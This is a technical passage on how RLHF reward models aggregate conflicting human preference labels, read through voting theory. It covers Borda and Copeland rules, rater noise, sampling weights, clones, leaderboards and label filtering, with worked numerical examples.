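With one rater for each pair, the three labels can form a ranking that no rater holds. The order b > a > c comes up 22 percent of the time, although none of the ten raters holds it. The labels can also form a cycle or one of two other rankings that no rater holds, so in total they fail to match any rater's view slightly more than half the time.

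Yet under all three schemes, the average number of wins is 1.2 for a, 1.3 for b and 0.5 for c. For any fixed set of rewards, the expected loss is also the same, because the loss adds one term per label and the expected label is always the pairwise share. The schemes differ in how much averaging happens before the reward model fits the labels. If the same prompt and responses appeared a thousand times, each time with a new rater who compared all three pairs, a reward model that had to give the responses the same rewards every time would fit the pooled shares and almost certainly put b first. A reward model that could fit each appearance separately would put a first in about six hundred of them.

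Real datasets rarely repeat a prompt with the same responses, so how much a reward model pools different raters' labels depends on how similarly it treats similar prompts.

### One label per pair and the recorded majority

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, treat one label per pair as normal practice, since a second label on every pair would double the cost of annotation. They argue that RLHF works well, even though the Borda count can fail to rank a Condorcet winner first, because a reward model trained on one label per pair agrees with the recorded majorities. If one response beats all the others in the data, it gets the highest reward, and if the recorded results form a complete ranking, the rewards are in the same order.

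The proof is by counting wins. In a recorded ranking of m responses, the top response has m − 1 wins, the next has m − 2, and so on down to zero. Since every pair has the same number of labels, responses with more wins get higher rewards, by the same argument that gives the Borda order. A response that beats all the others gets the highest reward, because it has m − 1 wins and no other response can have more than m − 2.

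The proof has a technical gap because it assumes that the loss has a minimum, and the loss has none when a response has won all its comparisons. A penalty on large rewards closes the gap.

A more serious problem is that one person's label stands in for the majority on each pair. Response a is the true Condorcet winner among the ten raters, but when a separate rater labels each pair, a comes out as the Condorcet winner only 36 percent of the time. Response b wins just as often. The full majority order, a > b > c, appears about a third of the time.

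More responses make this worse. Suppose 60 percent of raters prefer a response to each of its rivals, and the developer draws a separate rater for each pair. The probability that the response wins all its comparisons is 0.6 raised to the power of the number of rivals. That is 22 percent with four responses and less than 2 percent with nine, and OpenAI described using between four and nine. The reward model will follow the recorded winner, if there is one, but that winner will usually be some other response.

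So the theorem does not show that RLHF finds what most people prefer. It is also consistent with the Borda theorem, which gives the same order when applied to the recorded labels. If every recorded share is either 0 or 1, a response's total votes equal its number of majority wins. Xiao and colleagues call the agreement with majorities "largely incidental", a consequence of what labels cost, and warn that it may disappear if developers start collecting several labels per pair.

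They also show that cyclic preferences can make the reward model violate another common requirement, Pareto optimality, under which a voting rule must put x above y if every rater prefers x to y. If there is only one rater, who prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, the reward model gives x and y the same reward, even though every recorded comparison of the two favours x.

### Training on majority votes

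A developer who wants majority rule can get it by changing the labels instead of the loss. Xiao and colleagues propose asking several raters about each pair and recording only the majority's choice. Training on these labels ranks responses by how many others they beat by majority, which is the Copeland rule. Among the ten raters, a beats two responses, b beats one and c beats none, so a comes first. With the penalty at κ = 1, as in the earlier example, the rewards are 0.59 for a, 0 for b and −0.59 for c. The pooled labels gave 0.12, 0.17 and −0.29.

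Unlike the Borda count, the Copeland rule always puts a Condorcet winner first. So if more than half the raters rank a response at the top, as six of the ten do with a, the rule puts that response first. But it ignores the size of each victory, so b's nine-to-one victory over c counts the same as either of a's narrow wins.

One lemma in their paper covers both rules. If the developer gives each pair a total weight of 1 and splits it between the two responses in any way, the fully trained rewards will rank the responses by the total weight each receives. Splitting the weight according to the raters' votes gives the Borda order, and giving it all to the majority's choice gives the Copeland order. A developer could also choose something in between, such as recording a tie, with half the weight on each side, unless at least two thirds of the raters agree. Among the ten raters, only b's victory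 over c is that large. Response b would then have 1.5 points, a would have 1 and c would have 0.5, so b would come first again.

Combining several raters' answers before training is common, according to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*. When raters disagree only because some of them made mistakes, it is fair to call this cleaning up the data. When they want different things, it can change the winner. Suppose each pair is labeled by 101 fresh raters, an odd number so that no vote is tied. If the developer records every label, b finishes ahead of a about 80 percent of the time. If the developer records only the majority's choice on each pair, a comes first about 96 percent of the time.

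With few raters per pair, though, the majority vote still depends largely on chance. Three raters give a correct majority on a 60–40 pair only 65 percent of the time, and option a then comes first in 42 percent of cases, compared with 36 percent for single labels. Xiao and colleagues say the main limitation of their proposal is that it needs many more raters and labels.

### What pairwise shares leave out

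Anonymous labels don't show which answers on different pairs came from the same rater. In the earlier example, two raters rank b > a > c and c > a > b. If they swap their answers on a and b, the shares stay the same, but their first choices change from b and c to a and c.

Any rule that depends on first choices therefore requires more information than pairwise shares. Examples are electing the response with the most first places and the random ballot over three responses, which would never choose a before the swap and would choose it half the time afterwards. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove in an appendix that a rule's result can be computed from pairwise shares alone exactly when swaps like this one never change it. Among rules that assign points to positions, only the Borda count meets this condition, but other kinds of rule do too, including the Copeland and maximin rules. In its usual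 form, maximin ranks each response by its smallest share against any opponent. It would choose a here because a's smallest share is 0.6, compared with 0.4 for b and 0.1 for c.

Some sets of shares reveal more about first choices than others. If all three shares are one half, a could be the first choice of nobody or of half the raters. The ten raters' shares are more informative, because only a tenth of raters prefer c to b, and anyone who ranks c first must be among them. Working through the six possible rankings shows that a must be the first choice of 50 to 60 percent, b of 30 to 40 percent and c of at most 10 percent. These shares therefore identify a as the response with the most first places, although they don't determine the exact numbers.

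The problem gets worse when a developer wants to reconstruct the groups of people behind the labels. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, note that infinitely many mixtures of raters can produce the same shares of preferences, so nobody can recover the true mixture without knowing who gave which label. They instead aim for a weighted collection of reward models in which, for each pair, the models that favour a response have a share of the weight equal to the share of raters who favour it. A collection that matched the ten raters perfectly could give 10 percent of its weight to a model that ranks c first, or none.

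Finding a perfect match is hard even when the developer knows every share exactly. Some sets of shares cannot come from any group of people with consistent rankings. For example, 90 percent cannot prefer x to y, 90 percent y to z and 90 percent z to x, because each ranking agrees with at most two of those three preferences, so the percentages can total at most 200. This is easy to check with three responses, but for larger numbers, Halpern, Micha and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can always find a perfectly matching collection of reward models unless P = NP. An approximate match is much more manageable, because the number of reward models needed depends on the error the developer will accept, not on the number of raters.

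The shares also don't measure how much each rater cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues give utilities (numbers for how good each response is for each rater) that would produce the ten raters' rankings. Response a is worth 10 to the six raters who rank it first and nothing to the other four. Response b is worth 3 to nine raters and 1 to the last, and c is worth 2 to everyone. The average utilities are 6 for a, 2.8 for b and 2 for c. If a were worth only 4 to the six, they would still rank it first and every label would be the same, but its average would be 2.4, below b's. No method that uses only these labels can tell which response has the higher average utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a general version of this for every deterministic learning algorithm, however many labels it has.

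### Raters who sometimes change their answers

The result changes if raters are not perfectly consistent. Suppose each rater's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, so a rater who values a at u(a) and b at u(b) picks a with probability σ(u(a) − u(b)). A rater who strongly prefers a will nearly always choose it, while one who barely prefers it will often choose b. A label is still a random ballot, but chance now determines both which rater casts it and which option that rater picks.

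Applying this to the two versions of the utilities gives the following shares:

| Value of a to the six | Raters | a over b | a over c | b over c | Reward order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | consistent | 60% | 60% | 90% | b, a, c |
| 4 | consistent | 60% | 60% | 90% | b, a, c |
| 10 | noisy | 64% | 65% | 68% | a, b, c |
| 4 | noisy | 48% | 58% | 68% | b, a, c |

The noisy labels distinguish the two cases that were identical before. Response b won the Borda count because it beat c by nine votes to one, but those raters valued b and c only one point apart. Once raters sometimes change their answers, b's share of the votes against c falls from 90 to 68 percent. When a is worth 10 to the six raters who prefer it, their preference is strong enough that noise rarely changes their answers. In both noisy cases here, the reward order matches the order of average utility.

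That match is not guaranteed, as an example from Shirali and colleagues shows. Two types of rater are equally common, and three responses, here called x, y and z, have these utilities:

| Response | First type | Second type | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| y | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| z | 4 | 4 | 4 |

A number called the temperature sets the amount of noise by dividing the difference in utility before the formula turns it into a probability. At a temperature of 1, x has the highest Borda count, with an average of 1.07 wins against its two opponents compared with 1.02 for y. At a temperature of 2, y leads x by 1.07 to 1.04, even though the raters value the responses exactly as before. With no noise, the two types of rater split evenly on every pair, so all three responses tie. Shirali and colleagues describe the reversal for direct preference optimization, a method that trains a language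 model on labels without a separate reward model, but the Borda counts are the same for a reward model.

The reversal happens because probabilities cannot exceed 1. At a temperature of 1, raters of the second type already choose y over z more than 99 percent of the time, so valuing y even more highly could barely raise its share. At a higher temperature, the probabilities are further from 0 and 1, so a strong preference counts for more than a moderate one. When the temperature T is very high, σ(t/T) is approximately 1/2 + t/(4T), which is linear in t. The share who prefer one response to another then depends only on the difference between their average utilities, and the Borda order becomes the order of average utility. In this example, the top two responses swap at a temperature of about 1.6. But a high temperature also brings every share closer to one half, so the developer needs many more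 labels to tell which response is preferred.

Siththaranjan and colleagues identify another case in which the reward order follows average utility. Each response's utility must vary around its average in the same way, independently of the other responses, and a mild technical condition must also hold. This might describe small errors by similar people well, but it does not describe the ten raters, for whom c is always worth 2 while a is worth either 10 or 0.

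Noise can also come from carelessness, which is unrelated to how strongly a rater prefers one option. Suppose the six raters who prefer a to b choose at random half the time, because they are tired or in a hurry, while the other four always answer carefully. The six then pick a in 75 percent of their labels, and a's share against b falls from 60 percent to 45 percent. Someone who saw only the shares could not tell whether the six were careless or only slightly preferred a.

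## What happens when some pairs are compared more often than others?

The Borda theorem assumes that every pair of responses gets the same number of labels. Real datasets rarely meet this assumption, because a language model usually writes the responses, and it writes some kinds of answer far more often than others. Pairs with more labels count for more in the loss, even if the labels on each pair match the raters' preferences perfectly. Whether the fully trained rewards still follow some version of the Borda count depends on how the developer picks the pairs.

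### Drawing both responses from one source

Suppose the developer draws both responses in each pair independently from the same distribution, where μ(a) is the probability of drawing response a. If a language model writes both responses, which Xiao and colleagues describe as standard practice, μ(a) is how often the model writes a. If it writes the same response twice, there is no comparison to label.

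Two different responses a and c come up together in proportion to μ(a)μ(c), so their pair has that weight in the loss. At the minimum, the slopes with respect to r(a) must still sum to zero:

Σ over c ≠ a of μ(a)μ(c) [σ(r(a) − r(c)) − p(a,c)] = 0.

Every term contains μ(a), which therefore cancels. Adding a contest of a against itself to both sides, with a predicted and actual share of one half, gives

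Σ over all c of μ(c) σ(r(a) − r(c)) = Σ over all c of μ(c) p(a,c).

The right side is the weighted Borda count of a, which is its average pairwise share against its opponents, with each opponent weighted by how often the developer samples it. The left side is an increasing function of r(a), the same one for every response, so the rewards rank responses in the order of their weighted Borda counts. Shirali and colleagues prove this for direct preference optimization, and the same argument applies to a reward model. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) uses the same weighted score to analyze RLHF.

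If a language model generates the answers being compared, the weighted Borda count of an answer is the probability that a random rater prefers it to a new answer from that model. Using a different model to generate the answers can therefore change which ones get higher rewards, even if the raters stay the same.

For the ten raters, b's weighted Borda count minus a's is

−0.1 μ(a) − 0.1 μ(b) + 0.3 μ(c) = 0.4 μ(c) − 0.1.

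Response b gets the highest reward only if c makes up more than 25 percent of the sampling. Its one advantage over a is that it beats c 90 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for a, and this has little effect on the rewards if c is rarely sampled. The table shows the fully trained rewards when the developer samples a and b equally often, with c's reward set to 0.

| Share of sampling that goes to c | Weighted Borda count of a | Weighted Borda count of b | Reward of a | Reward of b |
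|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.555 | 0.495 | 1.23 | 0.98 |
| 25% | 0.563 | 0.563 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 33.3% | 0.567 | 0.600 | 1.03 | 1.17 |
| 60% | 0.580 | 0.720 | 0.79 | 1.47 |

A response's weighted Borda count differs slightly from the fraction of its comparisons that it wins, because the count also includes a comparison of the response with itself, scored as half a win. The two measures always give the same order when responses are sampled equally, but they can give different orders otherwise. Suppose the developer draws response a 60 percent of the time, b 10 percent and c 30 percent. Response a wins 60 percent of its comparisons and b wins only 57 percent, because b is mostly compared with a. The weighted Borda count is 0.54 for a and 0.56 for b, and the reward model ranks b first.

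Uneven sampling also changes the effect of a penalty on large rewards. With equal sampling, a penalty on the sum of the squared rewards preserves the Borda order at any strength. With unequal sampling, dividing the equation by μ(a) also divides the penalty term, so the penalty has a stronger effect on responses that the developer rarely samples. In the case just described, a strong enough penalty ranks a above b again, because b appears in few comparisons and its reward shrinks more. A developer can prevent this by weighting each response's penalty by μ.

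### Why more labels don't help

Sampling can reverse the order of two responses only if each wins a larger share of comparisons than the other against some opponent. This can't happen when the Bradley-Terry formula describes the raters, because the response with the higher reward then has the larger share against every opponent. When the formula doesn't describe the raters, the distribution of sampled responses can affect which one ranks first.

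Collecting more labels from the same distribution does not remove this influence. If c makes up 20 percent of the sampling, a million extra labels will only make it more certain that a comes first. Shirali and colleagues stress that the dependence remains even with unlimited data and complete coverage of the responses.

A very small change in sampling can reverse the order of two responses. In the earlier example with two types of rater and responses x, y and z, if the noise temperature is 1 and the developer samples x and y equally often, raising z's share of the sampling from 2 to 4 percent moves x ahead of y. The switch happens at about 3.7 percent. In direct comparisons y beats x 50.2 percent of the time, but x beats z 57 percent of the time and y beats z only 52 percent. Response y has the higher average utility, so the slightly more varied dataset leads to the worse choice by that standard.

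Shirali and colleagues also looked for this effect in surveys by the Pew Research Center. One question asked 5,101 people how likely they were to seriously consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. The researchers divided the participants into Republicans (45 percent), Democrats (48 percent) and people who named neither party or declined to answer (7 percent). They estimated each group's utilities from how often the group chose each answer, then used these utilities to calculate how pairwise comparisons between the answers would come out.

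With equal sampling, "not too likely" had the highest Borda count, although each group ranked it only second or third. "Not at all likely", which Republicans ranked first, had the highest average utility. Moving 20 percent of the sampling weight between answers changed which answer had the highest Borda count.

Shirali and colleagues found that changing the weights could alter the Borda order in 306 of 1,519 questions from 19 Pew surveys, and the top answer in 136. In half of the 306, moving less than 23 percent of the weight was enough. The other 80 percent of questions kept the same order whatever the weights, and in most questions the Borda order also agreed with average utility. The researchers suggest this is because the groups often answered alike. The analysis is limited because participants picked one answer about themselves and never compared two. The pairwise shares instead come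 from a model of each group, under the assumption that people within a group differ only by noise.

### Near-duplicate responses

Duplicates in a dataset can give a response extra weight without the developer intending it. Gölz and colleagues point out in a footnote that if a dataset contains several copies of a response c and the developer samples all the entries equally, the copies together act as a single c with a larger μ(c). Voting theorists call such copies clones, and the Borda count is not independent of clones, meaning that adding them can change the result.

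With one copy each of a, b and c, c has a third of the weight and b wins. Adding one copy of a reduces c's share to a quarter, and a and b tie. Adding a second reduces it to a fifth, and a wins. Extra copies of b also put a ahead, because they reduce c's share by the same amount. A developer who added near-copies of b because raters seemed to like it would therefore make b lose first place. However many copies are added, a majority still prefers a to b and a to c.

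Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, study copies that are close but not identical, such as two answers that differ by a synonym. They represent each response as a list of numbers, so that the distance between responses can be measured, and assume that raters value nearby responses similarly. A training method is robust to approximate clones if the change in rewards from adding a response shrinks to zero as that response gets closer to an existing one. They prove that the standard Bradley-Terry fit with a penalty on large rewards is not robust, even when the labels match the raters' choice probabilities exactly.

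The proposed repair changes the weights in the loss. It assigns each point in the space of possible responses to the nearest response in the dataset, and a response's weight is the fraction of the space assigned to it. The new loss multiplies the loss on each pair by the product of the weights of its two responses, and also weights the penalty. The equation for the minimum then has the same form as before, with these weights in place of μ, so the rewards follow a weighted Borda count whose weights the developer has deliberately calculated.

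Their illustration uses a square with sides of length 1 and responses at three corners, (0,0), (1,0) and (1,1), with weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of the last response at (0.9, 1) shifts most of that response's area to the copy. The copy has a weight of 0.395 and the original's weight falls to 0.025, while the other two weights change only to 0.34 and 0.24. The two near-copies have a combined weight of 0.42, compared with 0.375 for the single response. Equal sampling would have raised their combined weight from a third to a half.

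Suppose a, c and b occupy these three corners, in that order, and the ten raters treat the near-copy exactly like b. Adding the copy lowers c's weight from exactly 0.25, where a and b tie, to 0.24, where a leads slightly. Robustness limits how far the rewards can move, but it doesn't guarantee that two responses with nearly equal rewards will keep their order.

Procaccia and colleagues also tried the method on text. They had GPT-4o mini write descriptions of Paris and then play three types of rater, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. They trained small neural networks on one dataset with extra near-copies and one without. With the standard loss, descriptions about romance had the highest average reward without the near-copies, but art overtook romance with them. With the weighted loss, the averages for the three topics hardly changed.

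They designed the case to expose the problem and say it doesn't indicate how often clones cause trouble in practice. Their theorem also requires many labels on every pair, but each description of Paris appeared in only one comparison. They suggest grouping similar responses so that each group gets enough labels.

The choice of distance also matters. Two answers can share nearly all their words but differ by a "not" that reverses the meaning, and raters would not value them similarly. Even with a good distance, giving equal weight to equal volumes of the space is a decision about which opponents should count. A response in a thinly covered region gets a large weight because few others are nearby, even if nobody would ever write anything like it. Procaccia and colleagues note that other weighting schemes are possible.

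### Choosing the pair instead of the responses

A developer may also choose which responses to match with each other, for example by pairing answers that seem about equally good. Let n(a,c) be the number of labels on the pair a, c. At the minimum,

Σ over c ≠ a of n(a,c) σ(r(a) − r(c)) = Σ over c ≠ a of n(a,c) p(a,c).

Predicted wins still equal actual wins for each response, but predicted wins are now a different function of reward for each response, because each is compared with a different mix of other responses. With independent draws, n(a,c) is proportional to μ(a)μ(c), so the factor μ(a) cancels and the function is the same for every response. In general there is no such cancellation, so more wins no longer imply a higher reward. Gölz and colleagues observe that the Borda rule is undefined in this setting, because single responses have no sampling weights, and they see no obvious way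 to extend the theorem.

With the ten raters, a ranks first if the pair a, b gets more than 1.5 times as many labels as each of the other two pairs. When nearly all the labels compare a with b, a's lead over b approaches 0.41, the value that fits their 60–40 split.

This order differs from the ordinary Borda order but still matches a weighted one. With three responses, independent draws can produce any positive numbers of labels on the three pairs, provided each response's weight is inversely proportional to the number of labels on the pair that leaves it out. When the pair of a and b has 1.5 times as many labels as each other pair, c's weight is 25 percent, the same threshold as before. With four or more responses, such weights generally don't exist.

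The following example has four responses, w, x, y and z. Three of the six pairs get ten times as many labels as the others, so x is mostly compared with w, and y with z. The last two columns give the pairwise shares for two groups of raters.

| Pair | Relative number of labels | Share for the first, group 1 | Share for the first, group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| w against x | 10 | 73% | 50% |
| w against z | 10 | 95% | 90% |
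| y against z | 10 | 73% | 60% |
| x against y | 1 | 73% | 40% |
| x against z | 1 | 88% | 50% |
| w against y | 1 | 88% | 40% |

The raters in group 1 agree about the responses and differ only by noise. Their choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula with rewards of 3 for w, 2 for x, 1 for y and 0 for z. Response x wins only 36 percent of its comparisons because it is mostly compared with w, the strongest response, while y wins 64 percent because it is mostly compared with z, the weakest. A ranking by win rates would therefore put y above x. The Bradley-Terry loss recovers the true rewards and puts x above y, because it accounts for the strength of the opponents.

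Group 2 has ten raters with firm rankings. Six put y first and four put it last. Five put x above both w and z, and five put it below both. Nine prefer w to z. So y beats each of the other responses by six to four, and it wins a larger share than x does against every opponent. Any weighted Borda count would therefore place y above x. Yet the fully trained reward is higher for x (1.28) than for y (0.64), with w at 1.49 and z at 0.

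The correction for opponents produces the right order for group 1 but the wrong one, by any Borda standard, for group 2. Response x does about as well as w in their many comparisons, and w beats z overwhelmingly, so the fit gives x a high reward. Response y beats z only narrowly and gets a low one. Inferring from this that x is better than y would be sound if everyone shared the same scale of quality. The inference fails when people disagree, and the few labels that compare x and y directly have too little weight to correct it.

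A developer who wants the ordinary Borda order can restore it by dividing each label's weight by the number of labels on its pair. Each pair then has the same total weight, as the proof for complete data requires, and y moves above x. This method needs some labels on every pair, and it makes the rewards noisier because ten labels on one pair count as much as a hundred on another. For group 1, the ordinary loss would be better because its correction for opponents is accurate and uses all the labels efficiently. The developer therefore has to decide whether the raters' disagreements are mostly noise before choosing the weights.

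### Strong preferences and majorities

Labels on one pair can outweigh those on others. In a small dataset from Noothigattu and colleagues, a beat b 100 times, b beat c once and c beat a once, with no labels going the other way. These results form a cycle, so no ranking can agree with all three. If each pair had the same number of labels, the three responses would tie. With these numbers, the Bradley-Terry fit scores a about 4.7 above b and puts c exactly halfway between them. This ranking agrees with the result that has 100 labels and reverses the other two.

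Even when the majorities do form a ranking, the fit may not follow it. Noothigattu and colleagues describe this as a trade-off in which the fit preserves a strong preference even if it has to contradict a majority elsewhere. According to Xiao and colleagues, their counterexample relies on different numbers of comparisons for different pairs. But the same thing can happen with equal numbers. The ten raters' majorities rank a, b and c in that order, yet the fit puts b first when every pair has the same number of labels. Extra labels on the pair a, b would restore the majority order.

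Noothigattu and colleagues prove that merging two datasets can reverse the order of two responses, so that a gets a higher reward than b from each dataset alone but a lower reward from the combined data. This can't happen to a Bradley-Terry fit if both datasets cover the same responses and each has the same number of labels on all its pairs, because their Borda totals add up. It can happen when the two datasets spread their labels over the pairs differently.

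When some pairs are compared more often than others, adding a label that prefers b to c still never lowers b's reward relative to any other response and never raises c's, provided the fit is unique. The effects on other responses are harder to predict. In one of the random datasets that Noothigattu and colleagues generated, which had four alternatives, changing only the number of times b beat c reversed the order of a and d in a Thurstone-Mosteller fit. This could not happen in a Bradley-Terry fit to complete data, because changing the labels on b and c would not change the win totals of a and d.

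The fit also satisfies a form of Pareto efficiency. If one response has more wins and fewer losses than another against every other response, and wins most of their direct comparisons, its reward is at least as high. This condition depends on the number of wins, not the win rate, so it doesn't guarantee that y's reward is at least as high as x's in group 2. Although y wins a larger share of its comparisons with w than x does, x has more wins against w because it is compared with w ten times as often.

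### Leaderboards of AI models

Public leaderboards such as Arena use the same loss to rank AI models. Their users have different tasks and tastes, so the votes need not follow the Bradley-Terry formula. Gölz and colleagues report that Arena samples new and highly ranked models more often. They conclude that its ranking is very sensitive to which models it pairs, and that for some correlated choices of pairs the shortfall in average utility has no upper limit.

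If a, b and c were models on such a site and the ten raters were its users, equal numbers of votes on each pair would first rank b at the top, a just behind and c last. If the operator then matched the two leaders more often, a would overtake b once their pair had more than 1.5 times as many votes as each of the other pairs. The ranking would change even though no user's preferences had, because the operator used the early ranking to decide which pair to sample more.

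Companies can also influence the sampling by submitting several versions of a model. Hays and colleagues analyse the case most favourable to the leaderboard, in which all voters share the same preferences and the Bradley-Terry formula is exactly right. Even then, cloning a model can help the company, because each copy receives its own random votes and so has another chance at a lucky score. They call this the "lottery ticket" effect, and it would disappear with unlimited votes. A new entrant also changes the competition every model faces, but they prove that this changes any model's chance of winning by at most an amount proportional to 1/√s, where s is the number of votes per pair. In simulations based on Arena data, some models gained substantially in rank from one or a few clones.

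Under their remedy, You-Rank-We-Rank, each company ranks its own models. If the fitted scores contradict that ranking, the operator gives all the models involved the lowest of their scores. A company with two identical copies has to place one of them first. If the other copy scores higher, the operator lowers its score to match the first copy's, so the second copy gives the company no extra chance at a high score. The method also makes the overall ranking more accurate if companies rank their own models correctly.

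This removes the benefit of luck, but copies can also change a ranking when voters disagree, and that effect does not fade as votes accumulate. With unlimited votes, identical copies have identical scores, so taking the lowest score changes nothing. If the operator sampled all entries equally and the ten raters were voting, the company behind a could submit two extra copies, reduce c's share of the sampling to a fifth and move past b. The company behind b would do best to submit its model only once, and would benefit if others submitted more entries like c.

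## What happens when comparisons are missing or the reward model cannot fit them freely?

The Borda theorem assumes that every pair of responses is labeled and that the reward model can give each response any score. In practice, most pairs have no labels, and one network has to score every response to every prompt. Halpern and colleagues say these two constraints make the aggregation rule inside a reward model hard to see.

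### How many responses and how many raters

Raters for OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) ranked four to nine responses per prompt, but several newer public datasets have only two. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes an Nvidia dataset of about 40,000 pairs. Two different language models wrote the responses in each pair, and three to five raters judged them. The MultiPref dataset has four labels on each of its 10,461 pairs, but *ResponseRank* (2025) trains on only one of the four, drawn at random, "to simulate typical RLHF data collection". *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) says that a response typically takes part in only one comparison.

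Some datasets have more labels per prompt. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, collected 233,319 comparisons from people in five countries, and for 2,582 prompts at least ten people judged the same responses. Even with ten labels, the estimate of a 60–40 split has a standard error of 15 percentage points. For *TaP* (2025), language models rather than people judged every pair of the selected responses in both orders, which gives close to complete data. Labels may also depend on earlier reward models. According to the *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), raters saw rankings from the latest reward models as guidance.

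Companies publish little about their private data. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers disclose, counts about 160,000 comparisons in the datasets Anthropic released in 2022 and finds no figures for the size of Anthropic's later collections.

When a prompt has only two responses, the Borda count and majority rule always rank them the same way, because there is only one comparison. If that comparison has only one label, the recorded majority that the reward model follows in Xiao and colleagues' result is one rater's choice.

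### Pooling labels across prompts

A preference dataset with N responses often has N/2 comparisons, so it consists of separate pairs linked only by the network. The views of many raters can therefore shape the rewards only if the network applies what it learns from one prompt to others. Sun and colleagues contrast such datasets with public leaderboards, where 130 language models had on average more than 26,000 comparisons each.

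To see how the network links them, suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features, which are numbers that describe a response. The final layer of a reward model has this form, with features that the rest of the network computes. At the minimum, the slope of the loss with respect to each weight is zero, which gives

Σ over labelled pairs of [σ(r(a) − r(b)) − p(a,b)] × [f(a) − f(b)] = 0,

where f is the feature. This means that the average value of the feature among the winners is the same in the model's predictions as in the labels. If the feature is length and the responses that raters chose average 210 words, the predicted winners also average 210 words. A feature that is 1 for response a and 0 for every other response turns the equation into the balance behind the Borda theorem, in which a's predicted wins equal its actual wins. Without such a feature, the balance applies only to broader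 properties that responses share.

Now let a, b and c be three kinds of response, and suppose the ten raters rank the kinds as before on every prompt. For each of many thousands of prompts, the developer picks two different kinds at random, collects a response of each kind, and has one of the ten raters, drawn at random, compare them. If the network has one feature for each kind and none that distinguish prompts, each kind's predicted wins equal its actual wins, and b comes first, as with complete data. A network that could memorise every prompt would instead rank each pair as the one rater who labelled it did.

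This example assumes that the network's features group responses in the way that matters to raters. It also assumes that preferences are similar from prompt to prompt. If everyone wants long answers to half the prompts and short answers to the rest, a network that cannot distinguish the two halves will learn no preference about length. Finally, it assumes that each rater is equally likely to label any prompt. HelpSteer3-Preference instead used people with relevant degrees for science prompts and fluent speakers for each language, so the result for such data is closer to a separate election in each field.

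*Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* treats generalising to new responses and combining raters' preferences as two separate problems. When each pair has only one label, how the network generalises is also how it combines preferences, and this can't be inferred from the Borda theorem.

Raters also can't choose kinds of response they never see. Zhang and colleagues tested 21 language models on everyday prompts and looked for answers that reflected traditional values or put security first. For each type, 60 to 80 percent of sets of four sampled answers contained none. Asking one model for four answers with diverse values raised average coverage from 15 to 60 percent for traditional values and from 30 to 53 percent for security-first answers.

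### Filtered labels and favourites

Developers who collect several labels per pair often remove disagreement before training. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) had raters score each pair from −3 to 3, excluding zero, with the sign showing which response the rater preferred. The researchers kept the three scores closest to each other and discarded the pair if these were more than two points apart. For the remaining pairs, they rounded the average score to a whole number and left out pairs where the result was zero. Three scores within two points of each other can differ in sign only if they mix −1 and 1, and their average then rounds to zero. Therefore, in every surviving pair with three scores, all three favor the same response. The first filter removed 10 percent of the tasks, and 22 percent of the samples had a rounded average of zero. HelpSteer3-Preference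 followed the same procedure.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a guide for practitioners, recommends using three raters per pair and discarding pairs with less than 70 percent agreement, which again leaves only pairs on which all three raters agree. Suppose a developer does this with raters from a large population whose preferences split as those of the ten raters do. The filter keeps 28 percent of the pairs of a and b, and a wins 77 percent of those, with the same figures for a and c. It keeps 73 percent of the pairs of b and c, and b wins nearly all of them. A reward model that pools the surviving labels by kind gives a reward of 2.96 to a, 2.59 to b and 0 to c. The filter has put a ahead of b, although the raters' preferences have not changed.

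The question raters answer also matters. Zhang and colleagues describe preference datasets in which people choose a favourite from up to four responses. A developer can turn each choice into pairs in which the favourite beats each of the others. If the ten raters choose among a, b and c, then a beats b by 6 to 3, a beats c by 6 to 1 and b beats c by 3 to 1. The Bradley-Terry formula fits these results exactly, with rewards of log 6, log 3 and log 1. The rewards follow the number of first choices instead of the Borda count, because nobody reports a preference between two responses they did not choose.

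### When the loss has no minimum

The theorem also assumes that the loss has a minimum, and a single label on a pair is enough to break this assumption. The rewards then keep moving apart throughout training, but more and more slowly. If two free rewards start out equal and gradient descent with small, fixed steps takes 1,000 steps to bring them 5 apart, it takes about 145,000 steps in total to bring them 10 apart.

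*Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (Han, Luo and Xu, 2026) recounts Ford's 1957 condition for a unique finite solution to exist. For every way of dividing the responses into two groups, each group must have won at least one comparison against the other. The ten raters' labels meet this condition. If all ten had put c last, the scores of a and b would have risen above c's without limit, while a's lead over b would have settled at 0.41.

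Some datasets break the condition by design. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) describes a dataset in which 96 percent of prompts have exactly one accepted response, usually written by an expert, and most have two or three rejected ones. The accepted response never loses, and the data contain no comparisons between the rejected ones.

On complete data with free rewards, stopping early solves the problem without disturbing the Borda order. When training moves down the slope in small steps, r(a) changes at a rate proportional to

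m B(a) − G(r(a)),

where G is the predicted-wins function from the proof of the theorem. If two responses have the same reward at some moment, G is the same for both, and the one with the higher Borda count rises faster. Rewards that start equal are therefore in Borda order from the first step on, even if the loss has no minimum. After that first step they are proportional to each response's wins minus half its comparisons. For the ten raters, who compare each response 20 times in all, this gives 12 − 10 = 2 for a, 3 for b and −5 for c.

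A network has no such guarantee, because it can't change one reward without changing others. Suppose the network is a linear layer on fixed features, with all weights starting at zero. The first step gives each response its own score (2 for a, 3 for b and −5 for c) plus the other responses' scores, each multiplied by the similarity of their features. If each response has a similarity of 1 with itself, b and c have a similarity of 0.4, and a is unrelated to both, then b gets 3 − 0.4 × 5 = 1, while a still gets 2. Response a now ranks above b, because c's defeats also lower the reward of b, which resembles c. This happens whenever the similarity between b and c is above 0.2.

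Full training would put b first again, because these features can produce any three rewards. Strong weight decay keeps the weights close to zero, so it gives the same order as the first step, with a ahead of b.

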